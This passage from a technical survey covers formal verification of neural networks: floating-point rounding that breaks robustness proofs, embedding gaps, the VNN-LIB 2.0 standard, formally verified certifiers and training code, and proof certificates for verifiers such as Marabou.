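In an earlier experiment, reported in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used ordinary training for two networks, one on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs. They took 32 images from each dataset and adjusted them until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust. Then they ran the networks with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

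In 82 of the 320 cases, the network misclassified an image within the allowed distance, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these cases, and the other four implementations for between 8 and 18 each. A certificate can therefore hold for one implementation and fail for another on the same machine.

The 26% failure rate applies only to borderline images. For a typical image, the proof has a margin that rounding error is unlikely to exceed. The looseness of an incomplete verifier can also provide a margin. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the borderline versions. This margin is accidental, though, and Jia and Rinard also designed networks for which CROWN produced false proofs.

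Rounding can also cause false alarms. Cordeiro and colleagues mention competition benchmarks where a verifier reported a counterexample that did not exist for the floating-point version of the network.

Pham and colleagues repeated the same training run on different platforms and found a 2.9% difference in accuracy. The same training program can therefore produce a noticeably different network, so a certificate for one copy doesn't cover a copy retrained elsewhere. The 2.9% figure doesn't measure how much a finished network's accuracy changes when it moves to another machine.

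Cidon and colleagues found a 6% difference when they considered the whole image recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing. Much of that pipeline lies outside the network, so a proof about the network alone can't cover it.

### The embedding gap

A verifier may check inputs that have no meaning in the real world. The loan network takes 0 or 1 for each feature, but verifiers usually allow everything in between, because requiring exactly 0 or 1 makes the problem much slower to solve. Suppose we want to verify that the network's output is never strictly between 0 and 0.5. This is true for all eight applicants, whose outputs are 0, 0.5 or 1.5. Yet a verifier could report the counterexample (1, 0.6, 0), whose output is 0.1, even though the second feature, property ownership, can only be 0 or 1.

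That mistake only causes a false alarm, since a proof for the whole range also covers 0 and 1. Errors in the conversion code are more dangerous. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for preventing them and demonstrates it on a simulated car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind.

They model the complete program as s(u ∘ f ∘ e). The embedding e turns real-world quantities into network inputs, f is the network, u turns its outputs back into real-world quantities, and s is the rest of the system. The goal is to prove a property Ψ of the whole system, here that the car never leaves the road. Daggitt and colleagues introduce a property Φ of the controller in real-world units and a property Ξ of the bare network, and split the proof into three lemmas:

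1. For every controller h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)).
2. For every network g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
3. Ξ(f) holds for the actual network f.

Lemma 1 is about ordinary code and a model of the car's motion, so a person can prove it in a proof assistant, here Agda. Lemma 3 is a task for a verifier, here Marabou. The embedding gap lies in Lemma 2, which neither kind of tool handles well. Verifiers can't analyze arbitrary conversion code, and a proof assistant would require the user to write out Ξ by hand, possibly for thousands of inputs with no real-world meaning.

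In the example, the road is 6 metres wide, the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The controller receives the current reading a and the previous reading b, both measured from the middle of the road, and returns a change in velocity c. Property Φ requires that

|c + 2a − b| < 1.25 whenever a and b are between −3.25 and 3.25.

In the model, the car's next position equals c + 2a − b, plus the change in wind speed, minus twice the current sensor error, plus the previous sensor error. Its distance from the middle is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 3, so it stays on the road. The next sensor reading is then also within 3.25, so the same argument applies to the following step.

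The network doesn't receive metres, however. The embedding converts a reading a into (a + 4)/8, so that the range from −4 to 4 becomes 0 to 1. If x₀ and x₁ are the converted readings and y is the network's output, Φ turns into

2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25 for x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

Vehicle derives this version automatically from a specification in metres and gives Marabou one query for each way of violating it. It also generates a training objective and an Agda statement from the same specification. Without such a tool, developers have to write the property three times and judge informally whether the versions agree.

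If the deployed car converted readings with (a + 5)/10 instead, every reading would still fall within the range that Marabou checked, and Marabou's proof about the network would still be true. But an input of 0.6 would stand for 1 metre instead of 0.8 metres. Even a network that kept c + 2a − b at exactly zero under the intended conversion would let that value reach 1.95 under the wrong one, well over the limit of 1.25.

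Users still have to trust Vehicle, because the network is too large to represent in Agda and the Agda proof relies on Vehicle's report that verification succeeded. Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, so the proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. Daggitt and colleagues have also proved in Agda that the translations into training objectives and verifier queries are correct. That proof covers the algorithm, but not the compiler's Haskell code or the export to Agda. Vehicle also assumes that the network computes with real numbers, so it doesn't account for differences between that model and the deployed implementation.

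### Making the deployed network match the proof

Jia and Rinard warn that adding a safety margin to allow for rounding guarantees nothing. Even if a network is verified for ε = 0.1 and robustness is claimed only for 0.09999, an unsound verifier's bound can be wrong by much more than that margin when the network has unfavourable properties.

A better option is to fix the deployment environment and verify the model for that environment. If the order of operations never varies, interval arithmetic that follows the same order, with the same precision and rounding, is practically sound. However, the verifier's developers must then know every relevant detail of the deployed software, and the proof may become invalid when someone changes the batch size, a library or the chip. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest that sound verifiers state which implementations their results apply to. PyRAT's developers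 partly do this in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, where they claim floating-point soundness only for CPUs. But limiting the claim to CPUs doesn't fix the order of operations, as the tests on CPUs showed.

Exact arithmetic in both the verifier and the deployed network would also close the gap. But in 2020 Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered it, and they expected an exact verifier to be too slow.

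Integer networks are more practical. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold. With 64-bit integers, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is always 1. Developers usually convert the weights to 8-bit integers, though some networks allow each weight only two or three values. A good conversion preserves most of the accuracy, but this is harder with fewer possible values.

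Floating-point hardware can achieve the same effect if the numbers are coarse enough. Suppose every input to a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Each exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If no implementation's error can exceed E, and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, the computed sum is always closer to the exact sum than to any other multiple, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error.

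Mainstream verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN are designed for real numbers, so integer networks generally need other methods, such as SMT solvers that reason about individual bits, or integer programming. Some networks with binary weights can be translated directly into SAT problems. Fixed-point numbers, which keep a constant number of digits after the point, are a related option. Szász and colleagues note that the rounding errors in fixed-point arithmetic can be bounded, which makes practically sound verification possible.

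One could also verify the code that runs instead of the idealised network. General software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC can analyse low-level floating-point programs, so they could in principle close the implementation gap. But they would need the source code of every library involved, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that the tools have difficulty handling the size and complexity of neural network code. Automated testing currently finds more problems, but it does not prove the code correct.

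### Stating exactly what was verified

VNN-LIB 2.0, which appeared in 2026, requires users to declare the number type of every input and output. If a query declares single-precision floats, a proof has to hold for single-precision arithmetic. A user must declare the type "real" to let the verifier ignore rounding. These declarations let a reader see whether a proof covers the deployed arithmetic, though they don't guarantee that the verifier is sound.

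A query can now also refer to several networks, including two with the same structure but different weights. Users can therefore ask whether an integer version of a network always stays close to the original, and they don't have to merge the two network files to do so.

The standard works around the missing definition of ONNX with what *VNN-LIB 2.0* calls a network theory, a list of everything that a model format must define, such as its number types and the function that each model computes. A query has an exact meaning once someone supplies those definitions for a particular version of ONNX. The standard's developers formalised it in Agda to check that it is consistent, but the definitions for ONNX still have to come from elsewhere.

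Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a 2.0 version. The verifiers handled most of these and used the 1.0 version when a benchmark used something they didn't support.

The same competition changed how it checks counterexamples, because rounding affects those too. Earlier editions let a counterexample violate the constraints by a small amount. This enlarged the set of allowed inputs, so one verifier could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers checked the output by running the network on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime.

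If the output also satisfied the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample was correct. If it missed them by no more than 10⁻⁴, the organisers put the counterexample in a separate class, which earned full points but did not count against a verifier that had reported a proof. For example, if a violation requires h(x) ≤ 0 and the reference run gives 0.00005, the verifier that reported the counterexample and the one that reported a proof both keep their points.

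Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The reference run is itself a floating-point computation, so a different machine might classify a borderline case differently. If rounding in the reference run produces a violation, a verifier could lose points for a proof that is correct for the real-valued network.

SONNX, a working group that has been developing a version of ONNX for safety-critical systems since 2024, is meant to supply the missing definitions of ONNX operators. Its members include Airbus, Thales and several research institutes. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) says that the current ONNX standard only "more or less" meets the paper's requirement for a mathematical definition, and relies on SONNX to refine that definition.

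The group had not announced a release date when *VNN-LIB 2.0* appeared in May 2026, but it has produced early results, some of which Jenn (2026) presented at the DATE conference in *W03.3 SONNX*. Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, an announcement by a member company, describes two papers accepted at 2026 workshops and symposia. One defines operators first mathematically and then in terms of the implementation, and proves that the second definition matches the first. Developers can then extract C code from the second definition. The other does the same for whole ONNX graphs.

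The code published with *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* covers only some of the operators. Critical Software proposes using the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. A company that deploys a faster implementation would still depend on those tests, because the proof applies only to the reference code.

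## Proving the code of a verifier or a learning system

Developers can prove the code of a verifier correct, much as Critical Software did for its tensor operators. However, proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, according to *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). A verifier like α,β-CROWN, which combines several methods and runs on large libraries, would be very hard to prove correct. Tobler and colleagues instead chose a method that checks an output with a few subtractions and comparisons. Their program, which they call a certifier, is one of the few verifiers whose code comes with a machine-checked proof.

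### A robustness test that needs little code

The method comes from Leino and colleagues, who train networks so that their outputs change slowly. Suppose a network gives class j the highest score for an input x, and let i be another class. The margin is m(x) = fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x). A number L is a Lipschitz bound for the margin if

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Distance here means ordinary straight-line distance, not the largest change in a single pixel. If x′ lies within ε of x, the margin can fall by at most Lε between them, so

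m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε.

If m(x) > Lε, the margin stays positive at x′, so class j still scores higher than class i. When this holds for every other class i, every input within ε of x gets the same label as x, and the program can certify the output as robust.

If the margin is 2 and the bound L is 0.8, the margin can fall by at most 0.8 for ε = 1, so the output passes. For ε = 3, the margin could fall by 2.4, so the output doesn't pass. The test is sound but incomplete, since an output that doesn't pass may still be robust. L has to hold across the whole input space, and the network may change more slowly near x.

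To find L, the program works out how much each layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights M and then applies ReLU. The operator norm ‖M‖ₒₚ is the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the distance grows by at most ‖M‖ₒₚ per layer. In the final layer, the margin depends on the difference d between the weights for class j and those for class i. This gives

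L = ‖d‖ × ‖M₁‖ₒₚ × … × ‖Mₙ₋₁‖ₒₚ.

The program computes these bounds once per network and reuses them for every output. If it makes L too small, though, it will certify outputs that aren't robust.

### Three defects in the earlier certifier

Leino and colleagues had published a certifier of their own, without a proof of its code. Tobler and colleagues found three defects in it.

The first bug made L too small for networks with small weights. To estimate an operator norm, the code repeatedly multiplied a vector by the weights and rescaled it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it divided by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. This hardly changes the result for a long vector, but a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰ ends up with length 1/11 instead of 1. In a toy network whose first layer had a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code estimated the norm as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

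An attacker could make the error much larger and use the certifier's output to pass off a vulnerable network as highly robust. Halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves the true value of L unchanged, because the two changes cancel. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to the last two layers of an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits with 98.45% accuracy. The old certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples, meaning nearby inputs that the network labels differently, for 8,682 of the images it had reported as robust.

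The second defect concerned ties. The code raised each rival class's score by Lε and checked whether any of them reached the top score. It was supposed to leave the top class out of this comparison, but it left out every class whose score equalled the top one. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the output passed for any ε. Such an output has a margin of 0, so a tiny change to the input may alter the label. Tobler and colleagues searched for scores of zero and found inputs that triggered this bug for all three image networks in their study.

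The third defect was rounding. For a network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the floating-point code computed L as 0 and certified every output at every ε. The new certifier uses exact fractions. Its bound for the same network is 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is safe but far above the true value of about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸.

### Why power iteration gives no upper bound

Fixing all three defects would not have made the old certifier sound, because its algorithm, power iteration, approaches the operator norm from below. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches v. The operator norm is the largest such factor for any vector, so the estimate can't exceed it and usually falls short. If the first vector is perpendicular to the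 most-stretched direction, the estimate may never get close.

Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, a 2023 method that approaches the operator norm from above. The program replaces a matrix M with MᵀM several times, computes the Frobenius norm of the result, and takes one square root for each replacement. Each replacement squares the operator norm, and the square roots reverse this. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is never smaller than the operator norm, so the method gives an upper bound at every stage. The bound tightens because repeated squaring makes the largest stretch dominate the others.

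For example, the matrix that doubles the first coordinate of a vector and leaves the second unchanged has operator norm 2. The table compares the two methods on this matrix, with power iteration starting from (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

After two steps, both estimates are within 0.2% of the true value, but only the second is safe to use as L. With L = 1.997, a margin of 1.998 would pass the test at ε = 1, even though the margin could fall by 2.

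The program's own approximations must also err on the safe side. It rescales the matrix at each step, cuts the entries to 16 decimal places, and adds a bound on the resulting error. Exact fractions can't represent most square roots, so it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. Starting from 2, the method gives 1.5, 1.41667 and 1.414216 for √2, all slightly too high.

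### What the Dafny proof covers

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The programmer states what each procedure requires and what it guarantees, and Dafny rejects the program if it can't prove the guarantee. A loop also needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass.

The loop that computes L, for instance, starts at the last layer and works backwards. Its invariant is that the current number is a valid Lipschitz bound for the layers covered so far. Multiplying by the preceding layer's operator norm extends the bound to that layer, so once the loop has covered the first layer, the bound holds for the whole network. The final procedure guarantees that every output it accepts is robust. Each of the three old defects would have made a proof of this guarantee fail.

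The table gives the results for three networks. "Certified" is the share of test images that passed, and the last column includes only those that were also labeled correctly.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ε | Time to compute bounds | Certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
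| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

The verified certifier is almost as precise as the old one, which accepted at most 0.3 percentage points more images on these networks. Checking an output takes about 8 milliseconds regardless of the network's size, but computing the bounds is slow because the program multiplies large matrices of exact fractions. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as the others, so the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

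The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, so it can't handle even the loan network, which has a bias of −2.5. This restriction also limits the results. More advanced networks are certified and correct on 78.1% of CIFAR-10 images at the same ε, but nobody has proved the code of their certifiers.

Tobler and colleagues assume without proof the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts behind Gram iteration. These are standard theorems, so the main risk is a mistake in writing them down. Users also have to trust Dafny, its compiler and the hardware. The most serious gap is that the Dafny specification describes a network that computes with exact real numbers.

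### Rounding in the network

This gap may be harmless, since L usually overestimates how fast the margin can fall, and the excess could absorb the rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the same three networks and found counterexamples to the certifier's answers only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the values of ε in the table found none.

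The result changed when Murray tampered with the weights. The altered digit network adds a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and they have no effect on L. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the calculation creates rounding errors that remain after the subtraction.

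Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within ε = 0.3 that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false answers for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the CIFAR-10 images the certifier accepted). The Dafny theorem doesn't cover these networks because they have biases, but extending it to biases would not have helped, since the answers would still be correct in exact arithmetic.

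Murray therefore developed a stricter test,

m(x) > Lε + E,

where E bounds the effect of rounding on the margin, both at x and at every input within ε. Increasing L would not be enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new certifier rejected all the known false answers and certified nothing on the tampered networks. On the original digit network, the certified share fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, or to 32.95% when the certifier also used measurements from a double-precision run. Murray also ran Gram iteration in double precision and tracked its rounding error, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

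However, this certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has proved correct. Murray proved the theory in Rocq and checked that the code's real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the Dafny certifier's results on the three networks. A user must therefore choose between proved code for an idealised network and unproved code for a more realistic one. Claude Code and ChatGPT helped write both the Rocq proofs and the Python. This matters more for the Python, which has no check comparable to Rocq's. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so a person only has to audit the definitions, axioms and theorem statements.

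### Checking a verifier's rules for all networks at once

For larger verifiers, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mathematical rules are sound instead of proving that the code is correct. A verifier that propagates bounds has a rule for each operation, such as the two straight lines that enclose ReLU. A rule is sound if correct bounds on an operation's inputs always lead to correct bounds on its output. If every rule is sound, the bounds stay correct from layer to layer in any network built from those operations, so each rule needs to be checked only once.

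Their tool, ProveSound, takes a rule written in a small language called ConstraintFlow and turns it into a query for an SMT solver. For the upper line of ReLU, the query amounts to asking whether there are numbers l < 0 < u and a z between l and u such that

ReLU(z) > u(z − l)/(u − l).

No counterexample exists to the claim that the line u(z − l)/(u − l) is at or above ReLU(z) when l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u. If z ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) is 0 and the line is at or above 0. If z ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) is z, and the line exceeds z by (−l)(u − z)/(u − l), which is never negative. If a developer left out the "− l" in the numerator of the line's formula, the solver could return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1, z = 1, where the faulty bound is 1/2 but ReLU(z) is 1.

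Some rules also use bounds on units in earlier layers, whose connections aren't known in advance. ProveSound therefore builds a small symbolic network of only the units the rule needs, with unknown values and bounds, and makes no assumptions about the rest. Other rules contain a loop, such as one that substitutes linear bounds layer by layer until it reaches the input. The number of passes depends on the network, so the developer has to supply an invariant, which ProveSound then checks.

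Singh and colleagues applied the tool to the rules of several established methods, including interval propagation and CROWN. It proved each method's ReLU rule in under two seconds, but rules for fully connected layers took up to 15 minutes. The tool also detected randomly inserted bugs, although the slowest search took half an hour. The proofs cover networks with any number of layers, but only up to 2,048 units per layer for fully connected layers and ten inputs at a time for pooling. Singh and colleagues left out smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh because there may be no algorithm that can settle every query about them.

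These proofs don't cover the code that people run. A ConstraintFlow specification is separate from libraries such as auto_LiRPA, which Singh and colleagues consider too large and complex to verify with a tool like Dafny. ProveSound can prove a rule for the average of a given set of units, but such a proof would not have revealed the average-pooling bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, where auto_LiRPA averaged the wrong units. The queries also use exact real arithmetic, so they can't detect rounding errors.

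The tool is useful when developers change a rule to make a verifier faster, since the original pen-and-paper proof may no longer apply. Singh and colleagues used it to check two modified versions of the DeepPoly method, and it proved each rule in less than three seconds.

### Certigrad and the proof of its gradients

Training code poses a different problem, because the main thing to prove is that the gradients are right. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* describes the first system built this way, Certigrad, which dates from 2017. Its developers wrote it in Lean and designed it for models that make random choices while they run. The loss of such a model is an average over those choices, so the program samples some choices and computes a gradient from them. The main theorem is

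E[g(θ, X)] = ∇E[loss(θ, X)],

where θ stands for the weights, X for the random choices, g for the gradient that the program returns and E for the average over X. Any single gradient may be too high or too low, but the errors average out to zero.

A small example shows how attempting a proof exposes a bug. The function log(1 + eˣ) has the derivative eˣ/(1 + eˣ), but suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the claim that this is correct to the equation

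1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which nobody can prove because it is true only at x = 0. A test at x = 0 would have passed, since both sides equal 1/2 there. The failed proof also shows the programmer the right formula.

Certigrad's developers wrote a second version of its gradient code that saved time by reusing intermediate results. The new code was short, but the proof revealed two errors in it, one conceptual and one syntactic. The proof also revealed conditions missing from the specification, such as the existence of certain integrals. The theorem applies only to models that meet these conditions, so the developers wrote a program that proves them automatically and used it on the model they trained.

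They assumed basic facts about real numbers, gradients and integrals instead of proving them. This is risky, because a single false axiom can make every statement provable. The axiom "x/x = 1 for all x" looks harmless, but it fails to exclude zero, and so it yields

0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

The first draft of Certigrad left some conditions out of its axioms. The developers later added them, which made the theorem longer but required no changes to the code.

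The proof doesn't cover everything that runs. The theorem is about real numbers, but Certigrad computes with floating-point numbers and leaves matrix operations to Eigen, an unproven C++ library. The gradient theorem also doesn't cover the optimizer, which was Adam in the developers' experiment, or establish that the loss is the intended one. If a developer specified the mean of batch means by mistake, Certigrad would still correctly compute the gradient of that loss. On two processor cores, the system took only 7% longer than TensorFlow for each pass through the training data.

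### Successors to Certigrad

Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, now contains proofs of many facts that Certigrad's developers had to assume. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) uses it to compute derivatives and prove them correct. Given log(3/x), the tool returns the derivative −1/x, the condition x ≠ 0 and a proof that Lean checks. In a test, it succeeded on all 500 randomly generated functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. But it handles only functions of one variable, so it can't yet differentiate a neural network's loss with respect to all its weights.

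*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a full successor. It lets users define, train and verify networks inside Lean, with commands that resemble PyTorch's. George, Cruden and colleagues prove that backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gives the correct derivative for any well-formed network over the real numbers, provided that the derivative rule for each operation is correct. ReLU needs extra conditions because it has no derivative at zero.

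TorchLean also makes the shape of each array part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that combines arrays of incompatible shapes. This prevents a common kind of bug, but not errors that leave the shape unchanged, like the one in gpt-oss-20b.

Unlike Certigrad, TorchLean includes an exact model of single-precision arithmetic, with proofs about how its basic operations round. In one experiment on a neural controller, a search using this model took 1,212 seconds, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in PyTorch. Users can run the operations faster on a GPU, but George and colleagues have not proved that the GPU code agrees with the Lean definitions, and they list that agreement as an assumption.

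TorchLean's verification results are also modest. On 30 robustness problems for a digit classifier, its own bounds proved at most six, while an external program proved 13. Even those proofs depend on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can't be reasoned about in Lean. TorchLean can also check certificates from external verifiers.

Other projects prove smaller or more theoretical results. In *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster (2025) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the total correctness of two learning algorithms: gradient descent and the perceptron, an early classifier. Total correctness means that the program always finishes and gives a result that meets its specification. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) covers two older kinds of neural network.

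Language models may make such proofs much easier to produce. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) argues that they have made machine-checking research-level mathematics increasingly practical, and it includes Lean proofs of its two central theorems. It recommends Lean proofs for other suitable theoretical results in machine learning. Writing the proof in Lean could have prevented the error in Kingma and Ba's paper, because it would have required proving that Γₜ is never negative. It would not have checked the code of any program that runs Adam.

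## Checking each answer of a verifier

Proving a verifier's code correct is practical only if the verifier is small, and the strongest verifiers are large. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*). Instead, the verifier can produce a certificate with each answer, and a much simpler program, the checker, can use the certificate to confirm the answer. If a bug leads the verifier to a wrong answer, the certificate should fail the check. Developers of SAT and SMT solvers already use this approach.

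When a verifier reports a violation, the violating input is a sufficient certificate. Farkas' lemma, an old theorem about linear inequalities, makes it possible to certify a reported proof about a ReLU network as well.

### Farkas' lemma and a one-unit network

By Farkas' lemma, a list of linear equations and inequalities either has a solution, or one can multiply the items by constants and add them up to get something plainly false, such as −1 ≥ 0. The constants for inequalities can't be negative, because a negative constant would reverse the inequality. Finding suitable constants may take a lot of computation, but anyone who has them can check the contradiction by multiplying and adding.

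Consider a network with a single unit, y = ReLU(x), where x is at most 1. The claim is that y is always below 2. To look for a violation, the verifier adds y ≥ 2 to the constraints. Farkas' lemma doesn't apply yet because ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier splits on whether the unit is on or off, as in branch-and-bound.

| Case | Constraints used | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On (x ≥ 0) | y = x, x ≤ 1, y ≥ 2 | (x − y) + (1 − x) + (y − 2) | −1 |
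| Off (x ≤ 0) | y = 0, y ≥ 2 | (0 − y) + (y − 2) | −2 |

If the constraints held, every bracket would be zero or positive, and so would each sum. But the variables cancel, so the sums are −1 and −2 for all x and y. Neither case therefore contains a violation, and since the two cases cover every x, the claim is true.

The certificate is a proof tree. Its root holds the original constraints, each split creates a branch for every case, and each leaf holds the constants that produce the contradiction. In this example, the constants are all 1. If the unit computed ReLU(1.5x) instead, the constant for (1 − x) in the "on" leaf would be 1.5, and the sum would be −0.5.

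The checker walks through the tree and confirms that the root matches the query, that every split includes both cases, and that the constants at every leaf give a negative sum. SoundnessBench can miss a verifier that loses many branches, but a checker would reject the tree if even one were missing, such as the "on" case here.

Each leaf is easy to check, but a tree can have exponentially many leaves. This is probably unavoidable, because if every true property had a short certificate, then NP would equal coNP, which is unproven and may well be false.

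### Certificates from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to produce certificates. They knew of no earlier verifier that could do this. Marabou solves the linear part of each case with the Simplex method, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. It can therefore obtain the constants for Farkas' lemma with little extra work, by recording which multiples it used.

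A run may tighten the bounds on its variables many thousands of times, and storing every derivation would use too much memory. So for each variable, Marabou keeps one list of constants for the current lower bound and one for the upper bound, and updates each list when its bound improves. Some bounds follow from the ReLU function rather than from a sum of equations. For example, if y = ReLU(x) and y is at most 5, then x is at most 5. Marabou can store such a step in the tree as a lemma with the name of its rule, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

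Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 queries from the ACAS Xu benchmark. Marabou reported proofs for 113 of them, and the proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed at 77 leaves across 16 queries. They gave those 77 cases to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which showed in under 20 seconds each that none contained a violation. So some of Marabou's evidence was wrong, probably because of rounding, even though its answers were right.

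Producing the certificates added only 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the query. But Isac and colleagues had switched off some parts of Marabou that the certificates didn't yet cover, and the 5.7% probably doesn't include any slowdown from working without them. Preprocessing, which simplifies a query before the search begins, stayed on even though the certificates didn't cover it, so a bug there could produce a valid certificate for the wrong query. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still describes proof production as compatible with only some of the verifier's features.

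Certificates can also be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes algorithms that remove facts the verifier derived but never needed. The best algorithm made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the running time. The constants in a certificate may also speed up the search, because the verifier can use them to identify which constraints caused a contradiction and avoid repeating it. *PICID* (2025) develops this idea.

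### A checker with a machine-checked proof

The checker that came with Marabou is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it could make rounding errors of its own, and nobody had proved its code correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. They proved that whenever the new checker accepts a tree, the constraints at its root have no solution.

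The proof starts at the leaves, where it needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, which says that if there are constants with a negative sum, there is no solution. The harder half, that such constants always exist when there is no solution, affects whether a verifier can produce a certificate but not whether the checker is right to accept one. The proof then shows that any solution at a node also satisfies the constraints of at least one of its branches, so if no branch has a solution, neither does the node. Repeating this argument from the leaves up to the root shows that the whole tree has no solution.

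Imandra computes with exact numbers, so the new checker makes no rounding errors, but it is much slower. The table gives average times per query.

| Benchmark | ReLU units | Certificates | Marabou's solving time | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

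Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. With Imandra, checking an answer took more than four times as long as finding it, even though the networks were tiny and the test left out the 50 certificates of 5 megabytes or more. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to data structures such as lists, which suit proofs but slow the program down. They expect better data structures to help significantly. Until then, a developer could use the C++ checker for everyday work and run the Imandra one before deployment.

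They also disabled the lemmas based on ReLU, because Farkas' lemma alone can't justify them. Some queries got no certificate because Marabou had solved them during preprocessing.

### Certificates for faster verifiers

Marabou's certificates depend on the Simplex method, which many of the fastest verifiers don't use. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer designed a certificate format for any verifier that splits on units, which records only which units are on or off at each leaf. For the one-unit network, the tree would reduce to "x < 0 or x ≥ 0", with no constants.

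Their checker, about 800 lines of Python, reads the network from its ONNX file and passes each leaf to the solver Gurobi to check whether a violation is possible there. Duong and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to produce certificates in this format.

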